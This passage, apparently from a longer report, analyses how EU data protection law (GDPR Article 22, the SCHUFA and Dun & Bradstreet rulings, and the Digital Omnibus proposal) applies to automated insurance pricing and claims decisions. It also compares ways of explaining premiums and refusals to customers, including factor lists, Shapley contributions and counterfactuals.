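The right to human intervention mostly helps people who ask for it. Suppose an insurer's software refuses 1,000 applicants and 11.5% of them ask for human review, the same rate at which patients appeal Medicare Advantage denials. Nobody will look at the other 885 refusals.

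Even where an exception applies, an insurer may base an automated decision on health data only if the customer has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. An insurer that automates a burst-pipe claim therefore needs only an exception. To automate a life insurance application from someone with diabetes, it also needs explicit consent or such a law, even if the contract exception applies.

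### SCHUFA and decisions split between two companies

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase the data she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection authority of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed, and an administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

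The Court answered that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision, if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract. The Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases. Since the score played a determining role, calculating it was already a decision about the applicant.

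The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the automated decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score, and the bank could not explain it because lenders generally do not have that information. Two companies could then avoid Article 22 by having one calculate the score and the other sign the refusal. According to Noguera, companies generally believed before the judgment that involving a person at the last step would keep them outside Article 22.

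The Court did not define "draws strongly", a phrase it took from the question it was answering, so it is unclear what share of refusals would be enough. It also did not decide whether the bank, where an employee made the final decision, had itself made an automated decision.

### Credit, fraud and risk scores that insurers buy

The ruling covers only scores that predict whether someone will meet payment commitments. It applies almost directly if an insurer refuses cover or monthly instalments because of a credit score it bought. Fraud and driving scores fall outside its exact terms, but the same gap in protection would arise if an insurer relied on a score it could not explain.

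Whether calculating a score counts as an automated decision depends mainly on how the insurer uses the score. Suppose a car insurer declines everyone with a driving score below 40 out of 100. The score determines the refusal, so under the SCHUFA reasoning the company that calculated it has made a decision. If the same score is one of 20 rating factors and changes a €450 premium by at most €10, the insurer does not draw strongly on it. A score that can double the premium but never leads to a refusal falls between these two cases, and courts could reasonably disagree about it.

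Refusal rates alone can be misleading. If an insurer refuses 95% of applicants with poor scores, its underwriters may be following the score, or they may have reached the same conclusion from accident records. A regulator could find out which by resubmitting a sample of files with only the score changed.

A score company that makes an automated decision needs its own exception under Article 22. It usually has no contract with the customer, but the contract exception refers to a contract between the customer and "a data controller", so the company can arguably rely on the insurer's contract. Otherwise it needs explicit consent or a national law that authorises the decision. In SCHUFA's case, the only possible basis was section 31 of Germany's data protection act, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this section was compatible with EU law. The Court of Justice left that question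 to the Wiesbaden court, but added that SCHUFA would be breaching Article 22 if it had no valid legal basis.

It is less clear whether the ruling covers a score that an insurer calculates itself and passes to its own claims handler. The insurer can explain such a score, so the gap that worried the Court does not arise. But if the handler only confirms the score, the insurer's final decision may still be solely automated.

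### Six insurance decisions

| Decision | Does it meet the Article 22 test? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Instant online quote | Disputed | Whether a price affects the customer significantly |
| Renewal price that an agent may discount | Disputed | How much the agent can change, and the effect of the price |
| Rule-engine refusal of life cover | Almost certainly | Which exception permits it |
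| Third-party fraud score | Probably, if the insurer draws strongly on it | How strong the reliance must be |
| Flag that only delays payment | Disputed | How long the delay lasts and whom it affects |
| Claim paid in full automatically | Disputed, but usually lawful either way | Whether favourable decisions count |

Insurers can argue that an instant online quote is an offer and not a decision. A €450 quote for household insurance binds nobody until the customer accepts it, and the customer can go elsewhere. This argument looks weak since SCHUFA, which held that a credit score can be a decision, because a score is further removed from a contract than a price is. Insurers have a stronger argument that the quote's effect is not significant. A customer who can find similar cover for €20 less has lost little. But a young driver who receives only unaffordable quotes cannot legally drive, so the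 price has much the same effect as a refusal.

For quotes between these extremes, a court would have to decide what to compare the price with. In the earlier household example, the €450 quote was €250 above the base rate and €90 above the price without a recent claim, but it might still be €10 below the next-best quote. Comparing it with other insurers' quotes best measures what the customer loses by receiving it, but shows no loss if every insurer overcharges the customer for the same bad reason.

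If software sets a renewal price of €450 and an agent may take off up to 5%, the software alone has determined that the customer will pay at least €427.50. The discount therefore seems too small to count as human review of the price. The insurer has a stronger argument for human review if the agent can correct the underlying data, such as a claim recorded against the wrong person, but the agent still has to look at the case. If agents consider only customers who telephone, everyone else receives a solely automated price.

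A rule engine's refusal of life cover is the most settled case, because it closely resembles the online credit refusal in recital 71. The people who wrote the rule did not consider the individual applicant. If an insurer could argue that they made the decision, almost any software that follows written rules would be exempt. An insurer that refuses someone because of a diagnosis must both meet the legal requirements for health data and find an exception that permits the automated decision.

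If an insurer denies nearly every claim that gets a high fraud score from another company, and does so because of the score, the company that supplied it has probably made an automated decision. If an investigator reviews the claim afresh and often clears the customer, the score does not determine whether the insurer pays, though it may still affect how long the customer waits.

In 2021 an Amsterdam court held that an automatic, temporary block on Uber drivers' accounts after a fraud signal had no lasting effect and so fell outside Article 22. An insurer can make the same argument about a fraud flag that only delays a payment by three days. The argument would be much less convincing if the flag delayed a disability benefit by two months and the customer could not pay the rent. The effect depends partly on the customer's savings, which the insurer probably does not know when its software raises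 the flag. A short deadline for human review of every flag would avoid most of the problem.

Article 22 may apply even when software pays a claim in full. The article is not expressly limited to adverse decisions, and a payment has a legal effect because it settles what the insurer owes. One can object that the article exists to protect people from harm, and that a policyholder who receives what they asked for has not been harmed. This disagreement rarely matters, because an insurer that pays a claim is performing the contract and can probably use the contract exception. A claim is paid in full only if the policyholder receives the whole amount claimed. If they claim €5,000 for a kitchen floor and the software pays its own estimate of €4,200, the insurer has denied €800 of the claim.

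### Whether instant cover makes automation necessary

The contract exception is the most useful one for insurers, and its scope depends on the word "necessary". Insurers can argue that instant cover is impossible without automated decisions. Someone who buys a car on a Saturday evening needs insurance before driving it home, and no team of underwriters could price thousands of quotes an hour. Human review would also make cheap products uneconomic, since ten minutes of an underwriter's time may cost more than the whole premium for a short travel policy. The regulators accept in their guidelines that the volume of data can make routine human involvement impractical.

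The main reply is that an automated decision can be convenient for the insurer without being necessary for the contract. Insurers sold policies for centuries without them, and most European sales still go through agents and brokers. The guidelines also require companies to consider whether a less intrusive method would work. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice interpreted similar wording elsewhere in the GDPR as requiring processing to be objectively indispensable to the contract's main purpose.

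The insurers' argument about instant cover is stronger for acceptances than for refusals, and may justify automating only the acceptances. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 applications a day and its software would decline 50. Reviewing those 50 for ten minutes each would take about one underwriter's working day. The other 950 applicants could still get instant cover. The 50 would wait longer for an answer, but they would not have received instant cover anyway.

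A rule based on this distinction would be easy to evade, because an insurer could quote €5,000 for a €450 policy instead of refusing the customer. To prevent this, the rule would have to treat prohibitive prices as refusals, and someone would again have to decide which prices are prohibitive.

### Germany's insurance exception

Germany used the exception for national laws to settle part of this dispute. Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act lets insurers make solely automated decisions when they provide benefits under an insurance contract, but only in two situations.

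One of the cases in which section 37 allows an automated decision is when the insurer grants the request, for example by paying a claim in full. The claimant need not be the insurer's customer. A driver whose car someone else has damaged claims against that person's insurer, with which the driver has no contract. The insurer may therefore be unable to use the contract exception, but section 37 lets its software pay the claim.

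The other situation concerns binding fee schedules for medical treatment. If a doctor bills €300 for a treatment and the schedule allows €230, a private health insurer may automatically pay €230 and refuse the rest. The insurer must let the patient obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. It must tell the patient about these rights by the time it announces the reduced payment. Section 37 also allows insurers to use health data in both kinds of decision, provided they take suitable protective measures.

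Section 37 does not cover quotes or refusals of life cover, because those come before a contract exists. It also does not allow software to deny a burst-pipe claim, because such a claim involves no medical fees. An insurer that wants to automate these decisions has to rely on the contract exception or on consent.

The SCHUFA ruling may also have exposed a weakness in Section 37. The Court held that national laws authorising automated decisions must give people at least the rights to human intervention, to express a point of view and to challenge the decision. Section 37 expressly provides these rights for decisions under medical fee schedules, but not for requests that the insurer grants. A strict court might object to this omission, though people whose requests were granted in full are unlikely to bring a case.

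### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. It would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. It would also have let an insurer treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

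The change to the contract exception would have mattered more to insurers. It would have removed the argument that an automated refusal is unnecessary because an underwriter could have assessed the application. Insurers would still have had to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract. The safeguards and the rule on health data would have stayed. Under the accompanying recital, a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive, but would not have had to compare them with human review.

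The Commission said the changes would clarify the law and increase legal certainty. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, described them as a move away from the general ban. Both descriptions have some basis, because the three exceptions would have remained but the contract exception would have become easier to use.

National governments in the Council deleted the amendment from their first draft in February 2026. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) and urged governments not to reopen the issue. In a May draft, however, the Council of the EU (2026) reinstated the amendment in reworded form. The new version restored the right not to be subject to automated decisions, but its recital still appears to let companies automate a decision that a human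 could also make. That would preserve the part of the Commission's proposal most useful to an insurer defending an automated refusal of life cover.

Governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 after several more drafts, so the May wording on Article 22 may have changed again. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position and that the European Parliament should adopt its own in February. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Negotiations cannot begin until the Parliament has a position. Britain has already adopted a looser version of the test, but insurers in the EU must comply with the existing Article 22 until a new text becomes law.

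## What counts as an explanation of a premium or a refusal

The GDPR entitles some customers to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Insurers can provide this information in several forms, and one that helps a customer find a mistake in their record may not help them get a lower price.

### Explaining the model or the decision

A model explanation describes how a system works across all customers. For the household tariff that produced the €450 premium, it could be the full table of multipliers. A decision explanation gives the reasons for one customer's result. With a multiplicative tariff, customers who have the table and know their own zone, age band and claims history can explain their own premium.

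An average effect does not explain an individual premium set by a boosted model, because the effect of a recent claim varies between households. The insurer could truthfully report that a claim raises premiums by 25% on average, but that figure would mislead a household whose premium rises by 60% because of a claim.

Decision explanations can hide patterns across customers. In the earlier example of two areas, the blind model charges €460 in area 2, compared with an average of €400. "Your area added €60" is accurate, but it does not show that area matters only because of who lives there. A regulator looking for proxy discrimination therefore needs to examine the model, even if every customer receives a decision explanation. According to *From Explaining to Enabling* (Fernandes Machado and Huang, 2026), most research on explaining insurance models has served regulators and insurers' internal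 checks.

A 2018 article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell gives three purposes for explaining a decision: to help the person affected understand it, contest it and learn what would change it. A customer with a €450 premium might receive any of four forms of explanation.

| Form | What the customer might read |
|---|---|
| List of factors | Your zone, your age and a recent claim raised your premium. |
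| Contributions | Your zone added €124.17, the claim €69.17 and your age €56.67. |
| Similar customer | A customer of your age in your zone, with no recent claim, pays €360. |
| Counterfactual | Without the recent claim, you would pay €360. |

### A list of factors

A list of the factors behind a decision is easy to produce and reveals little about the tariff. It shows the customer which facts counted but not how much, so it would look the same whether a past claim added €5 or €90 to the premium. For some refusals, however, a list is almost a complete explanation. If a rule engine declines every flat that stands empty for more than 60 days, the customer needs to know only the rule and the number of empty days the insurer has on record.

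Lists of factors are most useful for contesting wrong data. A customer who has never made a claim will notice "one claim, March 2025" but may overlook "claims history". The insurer therefore has to state the recorded value as well as the name of the factor.

The largest experiment on this question concerned credit. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to judge five invented loan decisions, three of which were wrong. Everyone saw the applicant's profile. One group also saw all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the averages for past applicants. Besides the profile, another group saw only the factors the algorithm had used, how much each one mattered, and whether it counted for or against the applicant.

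| Error in the decision | Challenged by those who saw all the data | Challenged by those who saw the factors used |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data about the applicant | 92% | 94% |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | 71% |
| Relevant facts ignored | 51% | 40% |

The list of factors slightly helped people spot wrong data but made them worse at challenging bad reasoning. Among people who saw a combination of the two explanations, adding the exact decision rule reduced the share who challenged the overweighted factor from 71% to 59%. People who saw only the factors used were more confident that they could challenge a wrong decision (78%, compared with 72% of those who saw all the data), but they were worse at it overall.

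Belton and colleagues suggest that when people see a rule, they check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule makes sense. They did not design the experiment to test this explanation. The problem could be worse in insurance, because most people can see that a lender should not ignore an income of £280,000, but few know whether their street floods more often than the next one.

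### How much each factor contributed

An insurer can improve a list of factors by stating how much each one changes the premium, but in a multiplicative tariff that amount depends on the order of calculation. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players, resolves this by averaging each factor's amount over every possible order. The three factors behind the €450 premium can be ordered in six ways.

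| Order | Zone adds | Age adds | Claim adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone, age, claim | €100 | €60 | €90 |
| Zone, claim, age | €100 | €75 | €75 |
| Age, zone, claim | €120 | €40 | €90 |
| Age, claim, zone | €150 | €40 | €60 |
| Claim, zone, age | €125 | €75 | €50 |
| Claim, age, zone | €150 | €50 | €50 |
| Average (Shapley value) | €124.17 | €56.67 | €69.17 |

The three averages add up to €250, the difference between the customer's premium and the €200 base. In general, let v(S) be the price when only the factors in a set S take the customer's values and the others keep their reference values. With n factors, the Shapley value of factor i is

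φ(i) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that leave out i

The weight in the first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the factors in S come before i. With 20 factors there are about a million sets to price, so software usually approximates the result.

The argument for this method, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains, is that it alone satisfies four reasonable conditions. The contributions must add up to the whole difference, factors with identical effects must get equal amounts, a factor with no effect must get nothing, and when two models are added together, each factor's contribution must be the sum of its contributions in the two models. These are conditions for dividing an amount fairly, and they do not ensure that the result is useful to a customer who wants to pay less.

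Without the recent claim, the premium would fall to €360. The customer would save €90, not €69.17, because the claim multiplies a price that zone and age have already raised. Removing the age loading alone would save €75, and removing the zone loading alone would save €150. The three savings add up to €315, but there is only €250 to divide. No method can therefore give each factor its full saving and still explain the premium exactly.

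With refusals, the error can go the other way. Suppose an insurer refuses to cover a flat because it stands empty for 75 days a year and has had four claims in three years, and either fact alone would have led to refusal. The explanation gives each fact half of the blame, but a customer who corrects only one of them is still refused.

Customers are likely to make this mistake. In the user study behind *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to lay people, participants used importance scores to decide which features to act on first.

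The contributions also depend on the starting point. If the insurer starts from a reference household in the customer's own zone, which pays €300, the claim contributes €82.50 and age €67.50, although the premium is still €450. Software commonly starts from the average prediction, which can be even less helpful. Fernandes Machado and Huang describe a Florida policyholder whose predicted flood damage was 40% of the insured value, compared with an average of 32%. The contributions of the features the policyholder could change added up to almost zero, yet the same model predicted that changing some of them would reduce the damage to between 17% and 34%.

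Contributions may also feel clearer than they are. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) gave Shapley explanations to 40 people in a moderated study and to 107 online workers, and found that participants thought they understood less after being tested. In *Contextualising local explanations for non-expert users*, Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2021) piloted a car insurance pricing page and found tentative signs that adding context to the contributions improves understanding.

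### Correlated factors and explanations that misstate the model

Rating factors tend to be correlated, and software can handle this in two ways when it calculates v(S). The interventional version fills in the missing factors at random from all customers. The observational version fills them in from customers who resemble this one on the factors already known.

The choice between the interventional and observational versions can determine whether a protected characteristic appears in the explanation. In the two-area example, a member of the second group who lives in area 2 pays €60 above the average. The interventional version attributes all €60 to area. In the observational version, knowing only the person's group raises the expected price from €400 to €436, but adding the group once the area is known changes nothing. Group membership therefore gets €18, the average of €36 and zero, and area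 gets the remaining €42.

Both answers are defensible. The interventional one correctly describes the model's calculation, which does not include group membership. But it may involve pricing customers who cannot exist, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years of driving experience. The observational one shows that the price is connected with group membership, which a customer who suspects proxy discrimination would want to know. But it could also assign €18 to a characteristic that is correlated with area for an innocent reason. An insurer that provides contributions should at least state which version it used.

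Correlation can also push an important factor down the list. *Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) describes how factors that carry the same information dilute each other's contributions. If the insurer splits the 1.25 multiplier for a recent claim equally between two nearly identical records, such as "claims in three years" and "claim-free years", each contributes about €35 and now ranks below age, which contributes about €57. An insurer that reported only the top two factors would no longer mention the claim.

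Some explanations describe a simple approximation of the pricing model instead of the model itself. The popular method LIME slightly alters the customer's data many times, records the pricing model's predictions, and fits a linear model to them. The customer then receives an explanation of the linear model, which may approximate the pricing model poorly. Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2025), in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, warn that explanations added after training are not always faithful to the original model. For the Florida policyholder, LIME gave the building's crawlspace a weight of 0.19, while its Shapley contribution was 0.02. The two numbers measure somewhat different things, but a policyholder who received only one of them could not know that.

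An insurer can test a simplified explanation by using it to predict the real model's output. If the explanation implies that removing a claim would lower the premium by €90, the insurer can remove the claim from the input, run the model again and see whether the premium falls by that amount.

### Comparison with similar customers

People naturally compare themselves with others, but what they learn depends heavily on who chooses the comparison. If a customer pays €450 and a neighbour who differs only in having no recent claim pays €360, the customer can see that the claim adds €90 to the premium. The customer would learn little from a neighbour with the same record who also pays €450.

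In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) used invented cases, including one about car insurance, to test explanations that compare one customer with another. Sarah, a 35-year-old driver, did not qualify for the cheapest premium. The insurer justified this by describing Claire, a similar customer who had an accident the following year. When 65 people saw four kinds of explanation for the same decision, they tended to rate this kind as less fair than a statement of what would have changed the result. Some interview participants objected that one person's bad outcome proves nothing about another's.

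The differences largely disappeared among 325 other participants, each of whom saw only one kind of explanation or none. Since most customers receive a single explanation, its form may not greatly affect how fair they think the decision is. The participants were judging hypothetical decisions about other people, and a driver facing a higher bill may react more strongly.

Comparisons could be a powerful way to contest a decision. Researchers exposed the Italian birthplace surcharges by comparing drivers who differed only in birthplace. But an insurer is unlikely to volunteer the comparison that makes it look worst, and real customers' records are private. A tool that lets customers change any fact, including birthplace, and see the new quote would be more useful to them.

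Statistics about groups are less useful. One participant in the study by Binns and colleagues said of a figure for women whose bank accounts had been frozen, "That gives you nothing, no information you can do anything with".

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have to differ for the customer to receive a different result. "Without the recent claim, you would pay €360" is one, but the customer cannot undo the claim. A more practical search looks for the smallest change to the features the customer controls that brings the predicted result into a target range. If x is the customer's current data, x′ the altered data and h the model, the task is to

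minimise distance(x, x′), subject to h(x′) being in the target range and x′ being equal to x for every feature the customer cannot control

Suppose the tariff multiplies a €450 premium by 0.9 for a higher excess and by 0.95 for a leak detector, and the customer wants to pay no more than €400. The higher excess alone brings the premium down to €405 and the detector alone to €427.50, so neither is enough. Both together bring it down to €384.75, so the search recommends both. With a target of €410, it would recommend only the higher excess.

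The result also depends on how the insurer measures distance. An insurer that only counts changed features treats fitting a €50 leak detector and replacing a roof as equally easy. Even a cheap change may not leave the customer better off. For example, someone who accepts a higher excess pays more of the next loss.

A counterfactual explanation is the best of the four forms for changing a result, and it does not require the insurer to publish its tariff. But limiting counterfactuals to features the customer can control can be harmful when the customer wants to contest a decision. If the insurer has mistakenly attributed someone else's recent claim to the customer, advice about leak detectors will not reveal the mistake. A driver whose premium is higher because they were born in Ghana would get tips on driving less without learning that their birthplace had counted. An insurer that provides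 counterfactuals should therefore also list the facts it used, including those the customer cannot change.

The evidence that counterfactuals improve understanding is mixed. *Features of Explainability* (2022) reviews earlier experiments. In one, several kinds of explanation helped people predict what a system would do, but "what if" explanations worked little better than the others. In another, people who saw explanations contrasting the decision with an alternative felt they understood the system better, but they predicted its decisions no more accurately and tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022) found that people doing an abstract learning task learned more from counterfactuals that made the smallest possible changes than from ones chosen to look plausible.

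### Whether the recommended change would work

A model can predict a large benefit from a change simply because its training data include few similar customers. Fernandes Machado and Huang therefore require a recommendation to be valid, actionable and reliable. A valid recommendation brings the model's prediction to the target, an actionable one changes only what the customer controls, and a reliable one is likely to bring the actual outcome to the target as well.

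They test reliability with conformal prediction, a method that uses a model's past errors to put a range around each new prediction. They train the model on 60% of the data and measure its errors on another 30%, dividing each error by an estimate of how uncertain predictions are for that kind of customer. They then find the value that 80% of these scaled errors do not exceed, and use it to calculate an upper bound for any new profile:

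upper bound = prediction + (80% error value × local uncertainty)

A recommendation passes only if the upper bound, not just the prediction, is within the target. This rules out many changes that appear to meet the target only because the model's prediction is unreliable.

The method was applied to 57,832 real flood insurance claims from Florida. For one policyholder, the model predicted damage of 0.46 of the insured value. Moving some contents to a higher floor reduced the prediction to 0.31, below the target of 0.41, but the upper bound was 0.56. The model's typical error on new claims (0.195) was larger than the predicted improvement (0.15).

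None of the four recommendations listed for this policyholder passed the test, so Fernandes Machado and Huang instead preferred those with lower upper bounds. The one with the lowest bound, 0.45, apparently involved raising the house and adding a finished basement. Adding a basement is an odd way to reduce flood damage, but the model may have learned that houses with finished basements had smaller losses for other reasons. Conformal prediction cannot detect this because it measures prediction errors, not causation.

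The other dataset contained 98,058 synthetic car insurance policies modelled on a Canadian telematics programme. One high-risk driver had a predicted claim frequency of 22% a year and a target of 20%. Avoiding extreme acceleration reduced the prediction to 18%, but with an upper bound of 35%. Giving up rush-hour driving and extreme braking reduced it to 10%, with an upper bound of 20%, which just met the target.

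Fernandes Machado and Huang ran four search methods on 1,000 test policies, and only 0.2% to 3.8% of the recommendations passed the test at the 80% level. Those that passed changed an average of 2.7 of the three features the driver could control, compared with 1.4 for recommendations made without the test.

The statistical guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It ensures only that at most 20% of all customers both pass the test and have an outcome above the target. If half of all customers pass, up to 40% of them could still miss the target, and if only a fifth pass, all of them could. Fernandes Machado and Huang acknowledge that the guarantee covers customers drawn at random from the population, not a profile that a search has picked out for its low prediction. The guarantee also concerns actual claims, not underlying risk, so a careful driver who has one unlucky accident in a year counts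 as a failure.

A policyholder may care most about the price. If the insurer sets the premium from the model's prediction, a valid change lowers the premium even if the risk stays the same. Reliability matters more to someone who pays to raise a house, hoping to reduce damage, or whose discount could vanish when the insurer updates its model. The method cannot yet be applied to premiums directly, because it treats the frequency and size of claims separately.

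Fernandes Machado and Huang describe their results as illustrations. They did not test the recommendations on policyholders or check whether anyone who followed one had fewer claims. They also point out that two people can receive equally reliable advice but differ in whether they can afford to follow it, and that a customer who knows which answers lower the price may change the answers without changing the risk.

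### Models that are readable from the start

An insurer could avoid many of these problems by using a model that people can read directly. The GLM is the traditional example, but GLMs aren't always easy to read. *Towards Explainability of Machine Learning Models in Insurance Pricing* (2020) points out that people who call GLMs and decision trees interpretable are usually thinking of models with only a handful of factors. A GLM with 80 factors and dozens of interactions may be as hard for a customer to follow as a boosted model.

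The explainable boosting machine is a newer option. It uses small decision trees, as ordinary boosting does, but trains them on one factor at a time, cycling through the factors repeatedly in small steps. The trees for each factor then add up to a single table or graph. The software next looks for pairs of factors that interact and adds a table for each useful pair. On the logarithmic scale, the model is

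ln(prediction) = constant + Σ (effect of each factor) + Σ (effect of each selected pair)

If a recent claim matters more in one zone than in another, an actuary can see this in the table for zone and claims. The software can explain an individual price by reading off the customer's entries, without a second model that might be wrong. Krúpová and colleagues, who applied the method to the frequency and size of car insurance claims, show that these effects correspond closely to Shapley values. They caution that an effect can be divided between a factor's own table and its pair tables in more than one way, so the factor's apparent contribution may change when the insurer adds a pair. Even with readable tables, a factor's effect is not the same as the saving from removing it. Removing the claim from the €450 premium still saves €90, whatever share of the premium the explanation assigns to it.

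The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022) compared how well a GLM and XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient-boosted trees, predicted the frequency of car insurance claims. It scored them by Poisson deviance, a standard measure of error for counts, where lower is better.

| Model | Error on new data | Improvement on baseline |
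|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 33.86 | – |
| Best GLM | 32.17 | 5.0% |
| XGBoost | 31.29 | 7.6% |

The GLM's error was 2.8% higher than XGBoost's, and it improved on the baseline by about two-thirds as much. The explainable boosting machine might close part of this gap. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as comparable to XGBoost's, though this is a general claim and not specific to insurance.

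The commercial cost of a 2.8% difference in deviance depends on whether competitors use the more accurate model to attract the customers whom the GLM overcharges. The figure does not mean that premiums are wrong by 2.8%. Fernandes Machado and Huang think insurers are unlikely to give up better-performing models just to communicate with policyholders. That prediction is probably right, but an insurer that cites accuracy as its reason for using an unreadable model should be able to show how much accuracy it would lose on its own data by switching to a readable one.

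## What European law requires insurers to disclose

Under European law, insurers must give customers different information depending on the type of insurance, how much of the decision was automated, and whether the customer asks. Someone who buys household insurance in the EU gets a data protection notice and a product summary without asking, but neither is likely to explain why the premium is €450.

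### Notices about personal data

Article 13 of the GDPR applies to data that customers supply themselves, such as the address on an application form. When the insurer collects this data, it must tell customers why it wants the data, who will receive it and how long it will be kept. Article 14 applies to data from other sources, such as a register of past claims. The insurer must also name the source of this data, normally within a month. Customers can learn from this notice that the insurer consulted a register they had never heard of.

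If an insurer makes decisions that meet the Article 22 test, meaning solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, it must also disclose this in both notices, give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences for the customer.

The insurer usually writes one notice for all its customers before making any decisions about them, so the notice can explain only how the model works in general. A household insurance notice might state that software sets the premium from the customer's zone, age and recent claims, and that a claim in the past three years raises it. This could prompt a customer to check their claims record, but it would not reveal that the insurer had recorded someone else's claim against them.

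The insurer is also the first to judge whether its decisions meet the Article 22 test. If it concludes that a quote does not affect customers significantly, it can leave the logic out of the notice, and customers will have little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

### Product information and advice

The Insurance Distribution Directive governs how insurers, brokers and many comparison websites sell policies. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), which interprets existing insurance law for AI systems, summarises its main duties. Sellers must act honestly, fairly and professionally in the customer's best interests. They must give objective, comprehensible information about the product so that the customer can make an informed decision. Any policy they propose must fit the customer's demands and needs.

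For non-life policies, the customer also receives a short standardised document that sets out what the policy covers, what it excludes and how to cancel it. The document must include how and when to pay the premium, but not how the insurer calculated it.

A seller who gives advice must explain why the recommended product best meets the customer's needs, even if the customer doesn't ask. This applies whether the adviser is a person or a program, but the explanation covers only the choice of product, not its price. The directive also contains no general duty for insurers to give reasons when they decline an application.

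### The right to ask for reasons

Customers who want reasons for a decision can use Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles them to a copy of the data the insurer holds about them, normally within a month and free of charge. If the decision meets the Article 22 test, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to meaningful information about its logic. Articles 13 and 14 use the same wording, and for years lawyers disagreed about whether it required more than a general description of the system.

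In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled what insurers must disclose about automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more, and lost in October 2019.

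Dun & Bradstreet had given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". The score suggested very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with a refusal over €10 a month. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce the 2019 ruling, but the city decided that the company had already told her enough, although it had added nothing since losing the case. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what information the company had to give her.

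The Vienna court had appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the data used in her assessment, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated for other people with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. A household insurer giving an equivalent answer would disclose its table of multipliers and a year of other customers' prices.

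The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It ruled that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a particular result. The company must provide it in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand the decision from either. The Court linked these requirements to the right's purpose of letting people express their point of view and contest the decision.

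An insurer must explain an automated decision even when the software is complex. If 500 decision trees set a premium, listing the customer's path through each tree would be accurate but wouldn't help the customer understand the decision, so the insurer has to find a simpler description that is still true. People must at least be able to understand which of their data the software used.

The Court also suggested that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court did not require this method or say which changes a company should describe. An insurer could therefore advise a policyholder about leak detectors without mentioning the claim that raised her price, though it would then struggle to show that it had explained the principles it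 actually applied.

Customers still cannot easily check whether an explanation is true. CK had reason to be suspicious because her good score contradicted the refusal. The Court held that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the score it sent her and the profile behind the refusal. She would have found it much harder to detect a false explanation that matched the refusal.

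Article 15 also gives policyholders a right to a copy of their data, even when a decision does not meet the Article 22 test. The Court treated the credit profile that Dun & Bradstreet had generated as data CK could request. By the same reasoning, policyholders can probably ask for a driving score or for the insurer's estimate of how likely they are to renew. A renewal estimate would give them evidence of possible price optimisation, which a renewal notice does not provide. The insurer may have grounds to withhold some scores, such as one that would alert a suspected fraudster.

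### Trade secrets

If an insurer objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, the Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled that it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule because the balance depends on the individual case.

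For the household tariff, the insurer's objection would be weak if the customer wanted only the effect of the recent claim. If the insurer answers that the premium would be €360 without the claim, it reveals a multiplier of 1.25, but a competitor could learn the same number by requesting two online quotes that differ only in that claim, as the researchers did with birthplace in Italy. The insurer has a better case for protecting the full table, or the code of a boosted model that was expensive to develop.

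The ruling helps only customers who complain and pursue the matter. An insurer that refuses to explain a decision may then have to defend itself before an authority, but CK was still in court more than five years after winning her first case.

### A sufficient and an insufficient answer

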